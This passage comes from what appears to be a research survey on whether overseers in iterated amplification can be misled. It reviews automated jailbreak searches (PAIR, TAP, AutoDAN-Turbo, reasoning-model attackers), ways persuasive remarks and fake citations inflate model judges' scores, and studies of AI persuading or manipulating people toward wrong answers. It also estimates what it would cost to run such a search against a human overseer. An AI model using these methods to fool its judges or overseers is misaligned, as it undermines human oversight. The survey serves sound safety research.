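These shares alone don't establish transfer, since the requests GPT-4 complied with may have been the easy ones. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) provides better evidence, using a fixed set of jailbreaks and all 380 pairings of 20 open models. For each pair, the researchers measured how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted whether it would work on the other. The prediction was better when the two models represented text in similar ways internally, and no highly similar pair had low transfer. If shared internals explain much of the transfer between models, then transfer to people depends on how similarly human readers process these texts, which can't be determined by comparing models with each other.

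### Trees, strategy libraries and conversations

Mehrotra and colleagues' method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), turns PAIR's separate streams into a branching search. In each round:

1. The attacker writes four variations of every prompt it has kept.
2. An evaluator model deletes those that no longer ask for the same thing.
3. The target answers the rest and the evaluator scores the answers.
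4. If none has succeeded, the ten highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, for up to ten rounds.

Deleting off-topic prompts saves queries, and deleting low-scoring ones concentrates effort on the promising prompts. On 50 requests to GPT-4 Turbo, TAP succeeded on 84% with an average of 22.5 queries, compared with 44% and 47.1 queries for PAIR. Removing branching lowered TAP's success rate to 48%. Removing the off-topic check instead lowered it to 72% and more than doubled the average number of queries. TAP succeeded less often on Claude 3 Opus, at 60% with an average of 116 queries. Llama Guard, a model that screens answers for harmful content, lowered TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo only slightly, to 80%.

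PAIR and TAP start afresh with every request, but *AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) saves strategies for reuse. Whenever one prompt scores higher than another, a summariser model describes what the better prompt did differently. The system stores that description as a strategy, indexed by the target's answer to the weaker prompt. When the target later gives a similar answer, the attacker retrieves the strategies that raised the score last time. One strategy it found combines an expert's endorsement with testimonials from satisfied users, as advertisements often do.

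This took far more queries. The main learning stage went through 400 requests five times, with up to 150 attempts at each. In a final round, again with up to 150 attempts per request, the best version succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo, while a version with a smaller attacker succeeded on only 3% on Claude 2. Liu and colleagues also built a library of 21 strategies against the smallest Llama-2 model and used it unchanged on six other models, with success rates from 32% to 48%. They take this as evidence that strategies transfer, but some of these models were easy targets anyway. In the same paper, TAP reached 57% on Gemini Pro without any library, compared with 48% for the borrowed library.

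By 2026 a much simpler set-up could work. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) gave four reasoning models a harmful goal and let them talk to nine target models for ten turns each. Here the target did see the whole conversation, so the attacker could start with harmless messages and escalate. The attackers used flattery or rapport-building in about 85% of their messages, and an educational or research pretext in 69%.

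The paper's headline success rate of 97% means that, for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced an answer with the highest harm score. The rates for individual targets are more informative. With four attackers per request, GPT-4o gave such an answer to 61% of requests and Claude 4 Sonnet to 3%. The attackers also had some help. Their instructions suggested persuasive strategies, and simply ordering them to jailbreak the target didn't work.

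Reasoning seems to help attacker models. With the same instructions, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, got an average harm score of 1.8 out of 5, while DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model it was built on, got 0.9. Another attacker, Qwen3, mostly failed because it kept explaining its tactics to the target, which then blocked them.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. It found that more capable models are better attackers, but that success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. Attackers that scored higher on the social-science questions of a general knowledge test also tended to succeed more often. This is a reason to expect future attackers to be better at handling people too, though the study measured success only against models.

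### Results on models from 2026

The older methods still work on recent models, but much less often. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran them against three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A smaller version of TAP, with three rounds and four prompts kept per round, succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Claude Fable 5 and 8.8% to the newer Fable 5.1. Most of its successes again came early, about half in the first round. PAIR, with up to 96 queries, succeeded on 7.7% for Opus 4.8 and 4.7% for Fable 5, although neither PAIR run covered every type of request. Fixed disguises such as encodings and stock role-play templates worked in at most 0.2% of attempts.

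The attackers in these runs were open models of about 30 billion parameters with their safety training removed, presumably far weaker than their targets. If Panfilov and colleagues' trend holds, a stronger attacker would do better. Franco also used a different attacker for Fable 5.1, which may partly explain its apparent decline from Fable 5. Fable 5's lower rate under TAP came largely from empty responses, which it returned to 44% of the prompts in the comparison. When it did answer, TAP succeeded roughly 10% of the time, about as often as on Opus 4.8.

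In *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another in 945 contests over simulated tasks, and the attacker won 11.4% of them. The models had very different weaknesses as defenders. In repeat contests where the defender had to guard a secret, attackers beat Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 and Gemini in 3 of 60. When the attack relied on made-up authority, they beat Gemini in 26 of 60 and Opus 4.6 in none.

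Several defences lower these rates. Hagendorff and colleagues appended a fixed reminder to every message, telling the target to refuse if the conversation had been heading towards harm. On a small subset of requests, this reduced the average peak harm score that DeepSeek-R1 obtained from 4.0 to 2.6, but they didn't measure how much helpfulness the target lost. Developers can also use the attacker to train the target. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker model that improves through self-play, and reports that training on its attacks made GPT-5.6 significantly more robust. The gains were mainly against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while doing a task.

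### What the loop optimises

All these searches aim for a high score from a model judge, which only approximates whether an answer is harmful. PAIR used Llama Guard as its judge. On 100 test cases labelled by experts, Llama Guard missed 47% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 7% of the harmless answers. Chao and colleagues preferred it to GPT-4, which agreed with the experts more often but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless answers.

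False alarms matter more in a search than in a single test, because the search stops at the first answer the judge accepts. If each answer had a 7% chance of a false alarm, 90 independent tries against a target that never complied would almost certainly produce a false success. But the search had a 0% success rate against Claude-2, so flat refusals must rarely cause false alarms. Evasive or half-compliant answers are more likely to cause them, and a persistent attacker will get more of those answers.

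Franco rechecked every apparent success with five other models and counted only those that at least four confirmed. On Opus 4.8, 15.5% of PAIR's apparent successes met this standard, compared with 54% of TAP's. Defenders can also exploit a judge's errors. *Analyzing Defensive Misdirection Against Model-Guided Automated Attacks on Agentic AI Systems* (2026) tests misdirection, a defence that gives harmless answers designed to look like successful attacks. Without misdirection, PAIR reported success in 8 of 50 runs on one target and 12 of 50 on another, and 5 were real on each target. With misdirection, it reported success in 43 and 47 runs, and none were real.

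### The same loop with a person as the target

In principle, a person could take the target's place in PAIR. The attacker would write a message, the person would respond, and the attacker would revise the message. For a judgement failure, the loop wouldn't need a separate judge, because the argument is already known to be false and the person's verdict can serve as the score. None of the studies above tried this, so the costs below are based on assumptions.

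Suppose a person takes five minutes to read and answer each message, and their time costs $15 an hour. If PAIR worked as quickly on people as it did on GPT-4, a success would take about 24 messages, or two hours. PAIR's full budget of 90 messages would take seven and a half hours and cost about $110, which is thousands of times the price of a search against Vicuna but still affordable. AutoDAN-Turbo's main learning stage, with up to 300,000 attempts, would take as much as 25,000 hours. A search on GCG's scale would take about 21,000 hours for a single request, and GCG also needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a person.

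The larger obstacle is that people remember. If the chance of success on try k is p_k, given that the earlier tries failed, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If each try has a constant 3% chance of fooling a target with no memory, at least one of 90 tries will succeed about 94% of the time. If the target is instead a person who grows more suspicious after each failed attempt, so that the chance falls by a fifth each time, the overall chance of success levels off at about 14%. These numbers are invented, but they show that a high success rate within 90 queries may be mostly due to the target not remembering earlier attempts.

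Memory can also help the attacker. Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers relied on it to build rapport and escalate gradually, and human fraudsters do the same over weeks. A failed attempt seems to hurt the attacker when it exposes the tactic, as Qwen3's did.

An attacker could avoid suspicion by showing each message to a different person. But people vary, so a single reader who is persuaded may have been unusually trusting or careless. By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a message that persuades 10% of readers from one that persuades 20% takes about 200 readers per message. Testing 90 messages would therefore take 18,000 readings, 1,500 hours and $22,500, although dropping weak messages early, as TAP does, would reduce the cost. A company or a government could afford that, but the resulting message would work on a fraction of strangers and might still fail on the particular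 overseer the attacker wanted to fool.

Searching against a model and showing people only the best results would be much cheaper. How well this works depends on how well the attacks transfer from the model to people. In iterated amplification, H′ is an unusually good stand-in because it imitates the overseer, and it may have no memory of earlier attempts. Anyone who can query H′ freely can run the whole search for a few cents, and the more faithfully H′ imitates the human, the more likely the results are to work on the human too. Unlike a single node in the tree, the people running the system can log the queries, notice someone rewording the same argument 90 times, and cut them off.

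## Fluent arguments that mislead model judges

In iterated amplification, the models H′ and X stand in for the human at most nodes of the tree, so models do most of the judging. A fluent argument for a false answer could therefore do damage even if no person would believe it.

Developers rely on model judges, language models that score answers or choose between them, to grade other models and supply training rewards. Researchers can test a judge by adding persuasive text to an answer they know is wrong and checking whether the judge rates it more favourably. This measures failures of judgement rather than compliance.

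### Persuasive remarks in wrong maths solutions

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested model judges on mathematics because style has no bearing on whether a solution is correct. They took up to 100 questions from each of six maths benchmarks and had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate mistakes in arithmetic, logic or notation. Fourteen judges scored each solution from 0 to 5, with and without an added remark that contained no mathematics.

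The remarks use seven techniques, grouped under Aristotle's three modes of persuasion:

- *Logos* (reason): consistency claims that the judge has given similar work high marks before, and majority claims that most people agree with the solution.
- *Pathos* (emotion): flattery praises the judge's expertise, reciprocity asks for fair treatment in return for the author's effort, and pity pleads difficult circumstances.
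- *Ethos* (character): authority claims that an expert has checked the solution, and identity claims that a logical model would naturally agree with it.

The first label is generous, since neither of the *logos* remarks gives a reason to think the mathematics is right.

The table shows the change in score for four of the judges, averaged over the six benchmarks. The two Qwen judges are open models from Alibaba.

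| Technique | GPT-3.5 | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 2.5 72B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | +4.9% | +2.4% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Reciprocity | +2.6% | +2.1% | +2.6% | +1.6% |
| Identity | +4.6% | +1.5% | +1.1% | 0.0% |
| Authority | +4.6% | +1.4% | +0.9% | −1.0% |
| Flattery | +0.5% | +1.1% | +0.9% | −1.1% |
| Majority | +0.6% | +1.4% | −0.4% | −4.5% |
| Pity | −1.2% | +0.8% | −1.7% | −1.8% |

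GPT-4o resisted most of the techniques, and claims of majority support lowered its scores on every benchmark. But appeals to reciprocity raised its scores on five of the six benchmarks, by up to 4.2%. Appeals to consistency with earlier verdicts produced the largest average increase for all four judges. A human marker would know whether they had given similar work high marks before, but a model with no record of its earlier verdicts can't check.

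Hwang and colleagues conclude that larger models aren't much safer. Llama 3.1 70B gave inflated scores more often than the 8B version, and GPT-4o did so more often than GPT-4o mini. But the smallest models had some of the largest increases. On one benchmark, the average score given by Llama 3.2 1B rose by 53% when the remark claimed an expert's approval.

The changes in the table are small. The largest increase for these four judges was 8%, which raised GPT-3.5's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The original scores look like the bigger problem, since every solution was wrong and GPT-3.5 still gave most of the sets an average above 4. Judges also had to consider clarity and completeness, so it's defensible to give a tidy wrong solution some credit, but this makes it hard to say how many wrong solutions a judge would pass only because of a remark. The study also didn't test a neutral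 remark of similar length, so some of the change may come from adding any sentence.

Comparing two solutions shows more clearly whether verdicts change. Qwen 2.5 14B compared two sets of solutions to 100 questions, and set A won 36% of the comparisons to set B's 41%. When the researchers added remarks to set A only, it moved ahead of set B with consistency remarks (42% to 40.5%), identity remarks (41.5% to 39%) and authority remarks (41% to 40%). Most of set A's gain came from ties, so the remarks seem to have changed close verdicts more often than clear ones.

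Combining techniques had a much larger effect. On the same judge, consistency and identity together raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the benchmark. The average increase was 7.8%, about twice the sum of the two techniques' separate effects.

### Citations, length, majorities and fallacies

Other kinds of text besides persuasive remarks can also sway a judge for no good reason. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six model judges for 12 biases. In most of the tests, a judge chose between two answers, then chose again after the researchers changed something that shouldn't matter.

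Some verdicts change even when a judge sees exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, allow for this by calculating an excess,

E = CR − RR,

where CR is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the prompt is simply repeated, and RR is the share that stay the same after the change. Applying this formula to Ye and colleagues' results gives these ranges:

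| What the researchers added | Smallest excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|
| A fake citation in the worse answer | 1 point (GPT-4 Turbo) | 24 points (ChatGPT) |
| Padding in the worse answer | 2 points (GPT-4o) | 11 points (Qwen2) |
| A claim that most people prefer one answer | 13 points (GPT-4o) | 31 points (Claude 3.5) |

Invented books and quotations swayed the judges more than invented web links did. The size of the claimed majority made little difference. The judges did better at noticing faulty reasoning behind a correct final answer, and all six scored above 90% for resistance to the bias of overlooking such fallacies.

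Judges have improved since, though unevenly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) reports an overall bias rate of 35.2 for GPT-3.5 and 10.2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model. The rate for authority fell from 28.2 to 3.1, but the rate for majority opinion fell only from 43.6 to 19.5. Lukassen and colleagues tested judges as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found that the order of the two answers, a well-known source of bias in older judges, hardly affects the 2026 models.

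In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations still changed about 30% of the verdicts of every judge that generates text, including Anthropic's Opus with extended thinking. The same judges were good at spotting fallacies, though. When the researchers inserted faulty reasoning into the better answer, Opus detected it 93% of the time and Anthropic's smaller Haiku 97%.

The 30% figure probably overstates how often a citation misled the judge, because it includes verdicts that would have changed if the judgment had simply been repeated. The direction of the change also matters. Lukassen and colleagues point out that a fake citation can lend an answer authority or raise doubts about it. If it raises doubts, the judge may reject a good answer, which is an error but doesn't help an attacker who wants a wrong answer accepted. Similarly, Ye and colleagues found that emotional language had large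 effects, but mostly because judges marked emotional answers down.

The type of question may also make fallacies easier to catch. Ye and colleagues' fallacy test uses maths and science problems, where a judge can check the steps. Their citation test uses general user questions, where the two answers are often close in quality, so a small influence can determine which one the judge prefers.

A person supervising a judge could sometimes catch these errors by reading its explanations. Ye and colleagues, for example, found judges that gave a fake citation as a reason for their choice. But *The Silent Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o preferred answers labelled as an expert's, and *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges often change their verdicts because of such labels without mentioning the labels.

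### When a judge ought to change its mind

A model judge that ignored every argument would be immune to these attacks, but it would be of little use. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) examines this tension in law, where a court has to listen to both sides without simply siding with the better advocate.

The study used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 short arguments as advocates. Twenty judge set-ups then read the facts of a case with one argument for each side, always written by two different models, and picked a winner. The set-ups ranged from large commercial models to small open ones, and most models appeared twice, with more and with less reasoning.

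Each advocate argued for either side at random, so each should win about half the time if the arguments make no difference. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define a judge's persuadability as

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins for each advocate in n trials. A judge that sides with one advocate 75% of the time scores 0.25. All 20 set-ups scored significantly above zero. In the most lopsided pairing for each judge, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

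The legal substance of the arguments seems to explain part of this. In eight match-ups, an advocate model that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case argued against a copy of itself that hadn't. The informed copy won more often in all eight, though usually by a small margin. Most model judges were also easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Models probably know more American law, which may have helped them recognise strong arguments.

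Other features are harder to interpret. Arguments that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied on its purpose, but advocates may turn to purpose when the text is against them. The Qwen judges favoured the side that made more points, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the side that made fewer. Suttle and Lillis can't say how much of the persuasion came from content rather than rhetoric.

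Some of the instability had nothing to do with the quality of the arguments. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% for GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning. GPT-5 nano also had the lowest average persuadability of all the set-ups, apparently because it was so poor at telling the two sides' arguments apart that neither advocate gained much advantage. Yet it switched sides 82% of the time when it read only an argument against its initial view.

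The one-sided test is closer to an amplification tree, where usually no opponent criticises a subanswer. The strongest models did well on this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in 7% of cases with its larger thinking budget, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 11%. But Sonnet switched in 55% of cases when the prompt also contained its own earlier answer, followed by a user's argument for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the user. An overseer that discusses a subanswer with its author might be easier to mislead than one that only reads it.

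Because competent lawyers disagree about these cases, the study can show that arguments swayed the judges but not whether they should have. Telling justified from unjustified persuasion requires questions with known answers and arguments for both right and wrong answers. Hwang and colleagues used problems with known answers but argued only for wrong solutions, so their results can't show whether persuasion made the judges worse at judging mathematics or just more lenient overall.

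### Leniency and discrimination

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, did test both. Fourteen judges that can read images saw a picture, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question about it and a proposed answer. The answer was wrong in 96 cases and right in 84. The judges decided whether to accept the answer, which was shown either alone or with a supporting explanation.

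Some explanations were the reasoning a model produced with its answer, and some were plain justifications written afterwards. Others were written to persuade, using 41 techniques, 40 of them from Zeng and colleagues' list.

| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Model's reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
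| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Cai and colleagues separate two effects with signal detection theory, a standard method for studying decisions under uncertainty. If W is the share of wrong answers that a judge rejects and R the share of right answers that it rejects, then

d′ = z(W) − z(R) and c = ½[z(W) + z(R)],

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means that the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A lower c means that it is more willing to accept any answer. The explanations lowered c by about 0.4 on average and had no clear effect on d′. They had made the judges more lenient without making them noticeably better or worse at telling the answers apart.

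Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3%, because accepting more right answers nearly made up for accepting more wrong ones. That offset would shrink if an attacker submitted mostly wrong answers. If 90% of the answers were wrong, the rates in the table imply that accuracy would fall from about 46% with no explanation to about 35% with a model's reasoning.

Plausible support for the particular answer misled the judges. Across the 41 techniques, how rhetorical the arguments were did not correlate with how much they misled them. Generic filler made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations borrowed from other questions made them much stricter. This is worrying for oversight because a rule against manipulative language would not stop a wrong explanation that sounds honest. Judges also make more errors when AI agents give misleading accounts of their own work.

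The judges also disagreed about which techniques were most effective, with agreement of only about 0.15, where 1 would be perfect. The techniques that work best on one model are therefore a poor guide to what will work best on another model, and presumably on a person.

The effect varied widely between models. When the eight open models saw an explanation, the share of wrong answers they rejected fell by about 20 points. It fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six commercial models, but rose by 2 to 6 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 6 to 11 points for GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of questions, however, explanations did mislead Luna.

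### Warnings, reasoning and access to evidence

The simplest defence is to warn the judge. Hwang and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore attempts at persuasion and grade only the quality of the solution. This partly reduced the effect of appeals to consistency and pity but did little against appeals to identity or reciprocity. Cai and colleagues also tried a warning and found that it gave limited protection, which varied by model. Warnings may help judges less than they helped against persuasive jailbreaks because a judge has to decide whether the answer is right and can't simply refuse.

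A separate check could look for suspicious text before the judge reads it. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 to identify the bias in a prompt, each found 84% of the fake citations but only about half of the cases of faulty reasoning. Faulty reasoning is the hardest to screen for because finding it requires following the argument.

Results on whether reasoning helps model judges are mixed. Asking Qwen 2.5 14B to explain its scores step by step inflated them further, because the persuasive remarks often became part of its justification. But Ye and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made most judges more accurate, by 0.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and 7% for GLM-4, and the title of *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also suggests a benefit. In the legal study, large commercial models were usually harder to persuade when they reasoned more, while several smaller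 models were easier to persuade. Reasoning probably helps a judge that knows enough to check an argument, but it doesn't guarantee protection. Fake citations changed about as many verdicts for Opus with thinking as for judges without it.

Judges were also misled when they could see the evidence. Cai and colleagues' judges could see the picture throughout, but on average they still accepted more than a third of the answers they had called definitely incorrect before seeing an explanation. Many of the questions were hard for these models, which made the models easier to sway. But persuasive explanations also caused errors on easy questions that the judges could answer correctly by themselves. Having a judge work out its own answer before reading the proposed one helped inconsistently.

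Withholding explanations would remove their influence, but without them, Cai and colleagues' judges rejected about twice as many right answers. This problem would be worse in an amplification tree, where the overseer often has no picture to check and can assess a subanswer only through the reasons that come with it.

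## How well AI text persuades people

Persuasive text misleads model judges, but that is only indirect evidence about people. More direct evidence comes from having an AI try to change people's minds and measuring how often it succeeds. The results are relevant to the premise behind iterated amplification, because Christiano judges human security by whether other humans can reliably exploit us. If an AI persuades better than any human, that standard makes people look more secure than they are.

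### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, the people being persuaded rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. The AI persuaders were commercial models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to persuade by providing information.

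The researchers tried to make the human side hard to beat. They held a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 online workers and invited roughly the top tenth to compete against the AI. They also recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm and 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for, and they were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

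| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI shifted agreement by about 13 points. The last row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the other rows. Coaching let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI, see which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written in their place. It increased the shift they achieved by about one point, which could be chance. Of the people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

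In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months. This is reassuring about public opinion but not about oversight, because an overseer gives a verdict soon after reading the argument, and a wrong verdict stays in the training data even if the overseer later has doubts.

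### More claims in less time

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers made the AI write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. These restrictions reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, leaving an estimated difference of 0.0 points between it and the coached debaters, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

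Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came from fitting more factual claims into each conversation. An automated fact-checker counted about 37 checkable claims per conversation from the unrestricted AI and 12 from the restricted one. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders.

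The experiment supports an explanation based on volume and speed, but it can't separate the two because the restriction changed both. It also can't show why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that a particular reader cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, or have too little time to think of objections before the next message arrives.

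Coaching might seem to count against the explanation, because it led the debaters to make 54% more claims without making them significantly more persuasive. But the relationship seems to depend on proportional increases. If going from 12 claims to 37 is worth 4.2 points, then a 54% increase should be worth about

4.2 × ln(1.54) / ln(37/12) ≈ 1.6 points,

which is within the margin of error of what the researchers found.

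Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and participants were very poor at telling them apart. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Accuracy varied widely between models, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. So some participants probably changed their minds for good reasons, but they would have had trouble knowing whether they had.

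### What a stronger persuader means for the premise

These results weaken the case for human security in one respect. The premise only requires people to be hard to fool while the AI is still weak. But anyone building such a system now would presumably start from a trained language model, and such models already out-persuade champion debaters in text. How well people resist being fooled by other humans is therefore the wrong measure, even for the first round.

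However, the experiments don't show that AI can reliably exploit people. A shift of 13 points out of 100 is large for a short conversation, but about half of the people who began opposed to a position still didn't support it afterwards. Turning an overseer against the rest of the group would also take much more than changing their mind about a policy question, and none of the participants had to act against their colleagues or abandon a responsibility.

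The tie with the restricted AI also suggests a practical defence. A system could cap the length of the answers an overseer reads and let the overseer set the pace. At least for the models in this study, the AI would then be about as persuasive as a very good human debater. A more capable model might be more persuasive within the same limits, so the limits would need retesting with each generation.

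### Whether manipulation works better than argument

The AI in those policy conversations had instructions to inform people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), tested what happens when an AI also uses manipulative tactics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro tried to steer each of 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India towards one side of a public policy, one of two fictitious investment funds or one of two fictitious health supplements.

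The model had the same hidden goal in both versions. In one, it was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the other, it was told not to deceive people or invent facts. The control group read cards with one-sided arguments. The table shows what percentage of people switched to the side that the model or the cards favoured, out of those who started on the other side. The percentages are calculated from the study's published counts and odds ratios.

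| Subject | Cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

For policy and finance, both versions of the AI did much better than the cards, and the small differences between the two versions could be due to chance. For health, only the manipulative version beat the cards. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users, and participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health. Results in India differed from those in the UK and US on most measures.

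Behaviour changed less than beliefs did. In the finance task, 62% of people who talked to the manipulative AI and 60% of those who talked to the other version staked a small bonus on the investments they chose, compared with 52% of those who read cards. More people also agreed to sign a petition about the policy they had discussed. But the AI had no significant effect on donations to a campaign group or on giving up part of a bonus for a supplement trial. The study compared the AI with one-sided cards and not with human persuaders, so it can't show whether people would have done as well.

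The researchers also checked whether manipulative language predicted success. In the policy conversations, a model judge looked for eight cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and pressure to conform. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they didn't. However, the number of people who changed their minds about the policy did not differ significantly between the two sets of instructions.

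Among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while blaming an out-group and casting doubt on people's other sources of information were associated with more. These correlations are unreliable. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct them for the number of cues and outcomes they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. The model judge was also only 57% accurate on a set of difficult examples. Even a reliable correlation would be hard to interpret, since the model might appeal to fear because someone is already resisting.

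Overall, the amount of manipulative language the AI used was a poor predictor of whether it persuaded people. Cai and colleagues found something similar with model judges.

### Persuading people that wrong answers are right

An overseer has to decide whether an answer is correct. Quiz questions come closer to measuring this than policy opinions or donations do. In Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, people earned money for correctly answering two-option questions while a persuader argued for one of the options. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, or a person who earned a bonus for succeeding. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader the right or wrong answer to each question.

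People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. When the persuader argued for wrong answers, accuracy fell to 62.4% with a human persuader and 55.1% with Claude. When it argued for right answers, accuracy rose to 78.0% with a human and 82.4% with Claude. Claude's arguments for right answers therefore helped people about as much as its arguments for wrong answers hurt them. In a second study, deceptive arguments from the open model DeepSeek v3 reduced accuracy from 75.3% to 57.8%.

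Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude did better partly because it used more words expressing complete certainty. But in the later policy experiments, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive. Confidence may matter more in a short exchange about trivia than in a long discussion of policy. The number of claims explains the later results better than confidence does.

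Participants became somewhat more wary as the quiz went on. Claude's success rate at persuading them of wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success rate with right answers didn't fall significantly. People who had stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). They seem to have noticed that Claude was wrong on questions they understood and then trusted it less on others.

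This defence works only if people can catch some of the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when errors are hard to catch. The questions covered physics, probability, logic and facts, and students answered them correctly only about half the time. In the first experiment, each of 123 students had five short conversations with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned. After each conversation, the student learned the correct answer.

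On the fifth question, which the student had been very unsure about, the AI always argued against the student's original answer. If the AI had been right in the first four conversations, it persuaded the student over 95% of the time. If it had been wrong in all four, it still succeeded 61% of the time, compared with about 40% if students had switched only by chance. Students accepted false answers 82% of the time and true ones 76%, which was not a significant difference. These rates are high partly because the students had so little confidence to begin with, about 21% on average.

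Later experiments showed that learning whether to trust an AI depended on feedback. When people were told the correct answers, a reliable AI persuaded them 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21%. When they weren't, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Jones and colleagues conclude that without feedback, the AI's record made no difference.

An overseer in iterated amplification gets no such feedback either, because H's own verdict is the standard. The overseer might still notice unreliable subanswers, as the quiz takers seem to have done, if the subanswers contradict each other or H can check them independently. But that wouldn't reveal the cause. The students in the first experiment thought a bad adviser was about as likely to be making mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. The cause matters to an overseer because redundancy does little against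 a deliberate attack.

### Warnings

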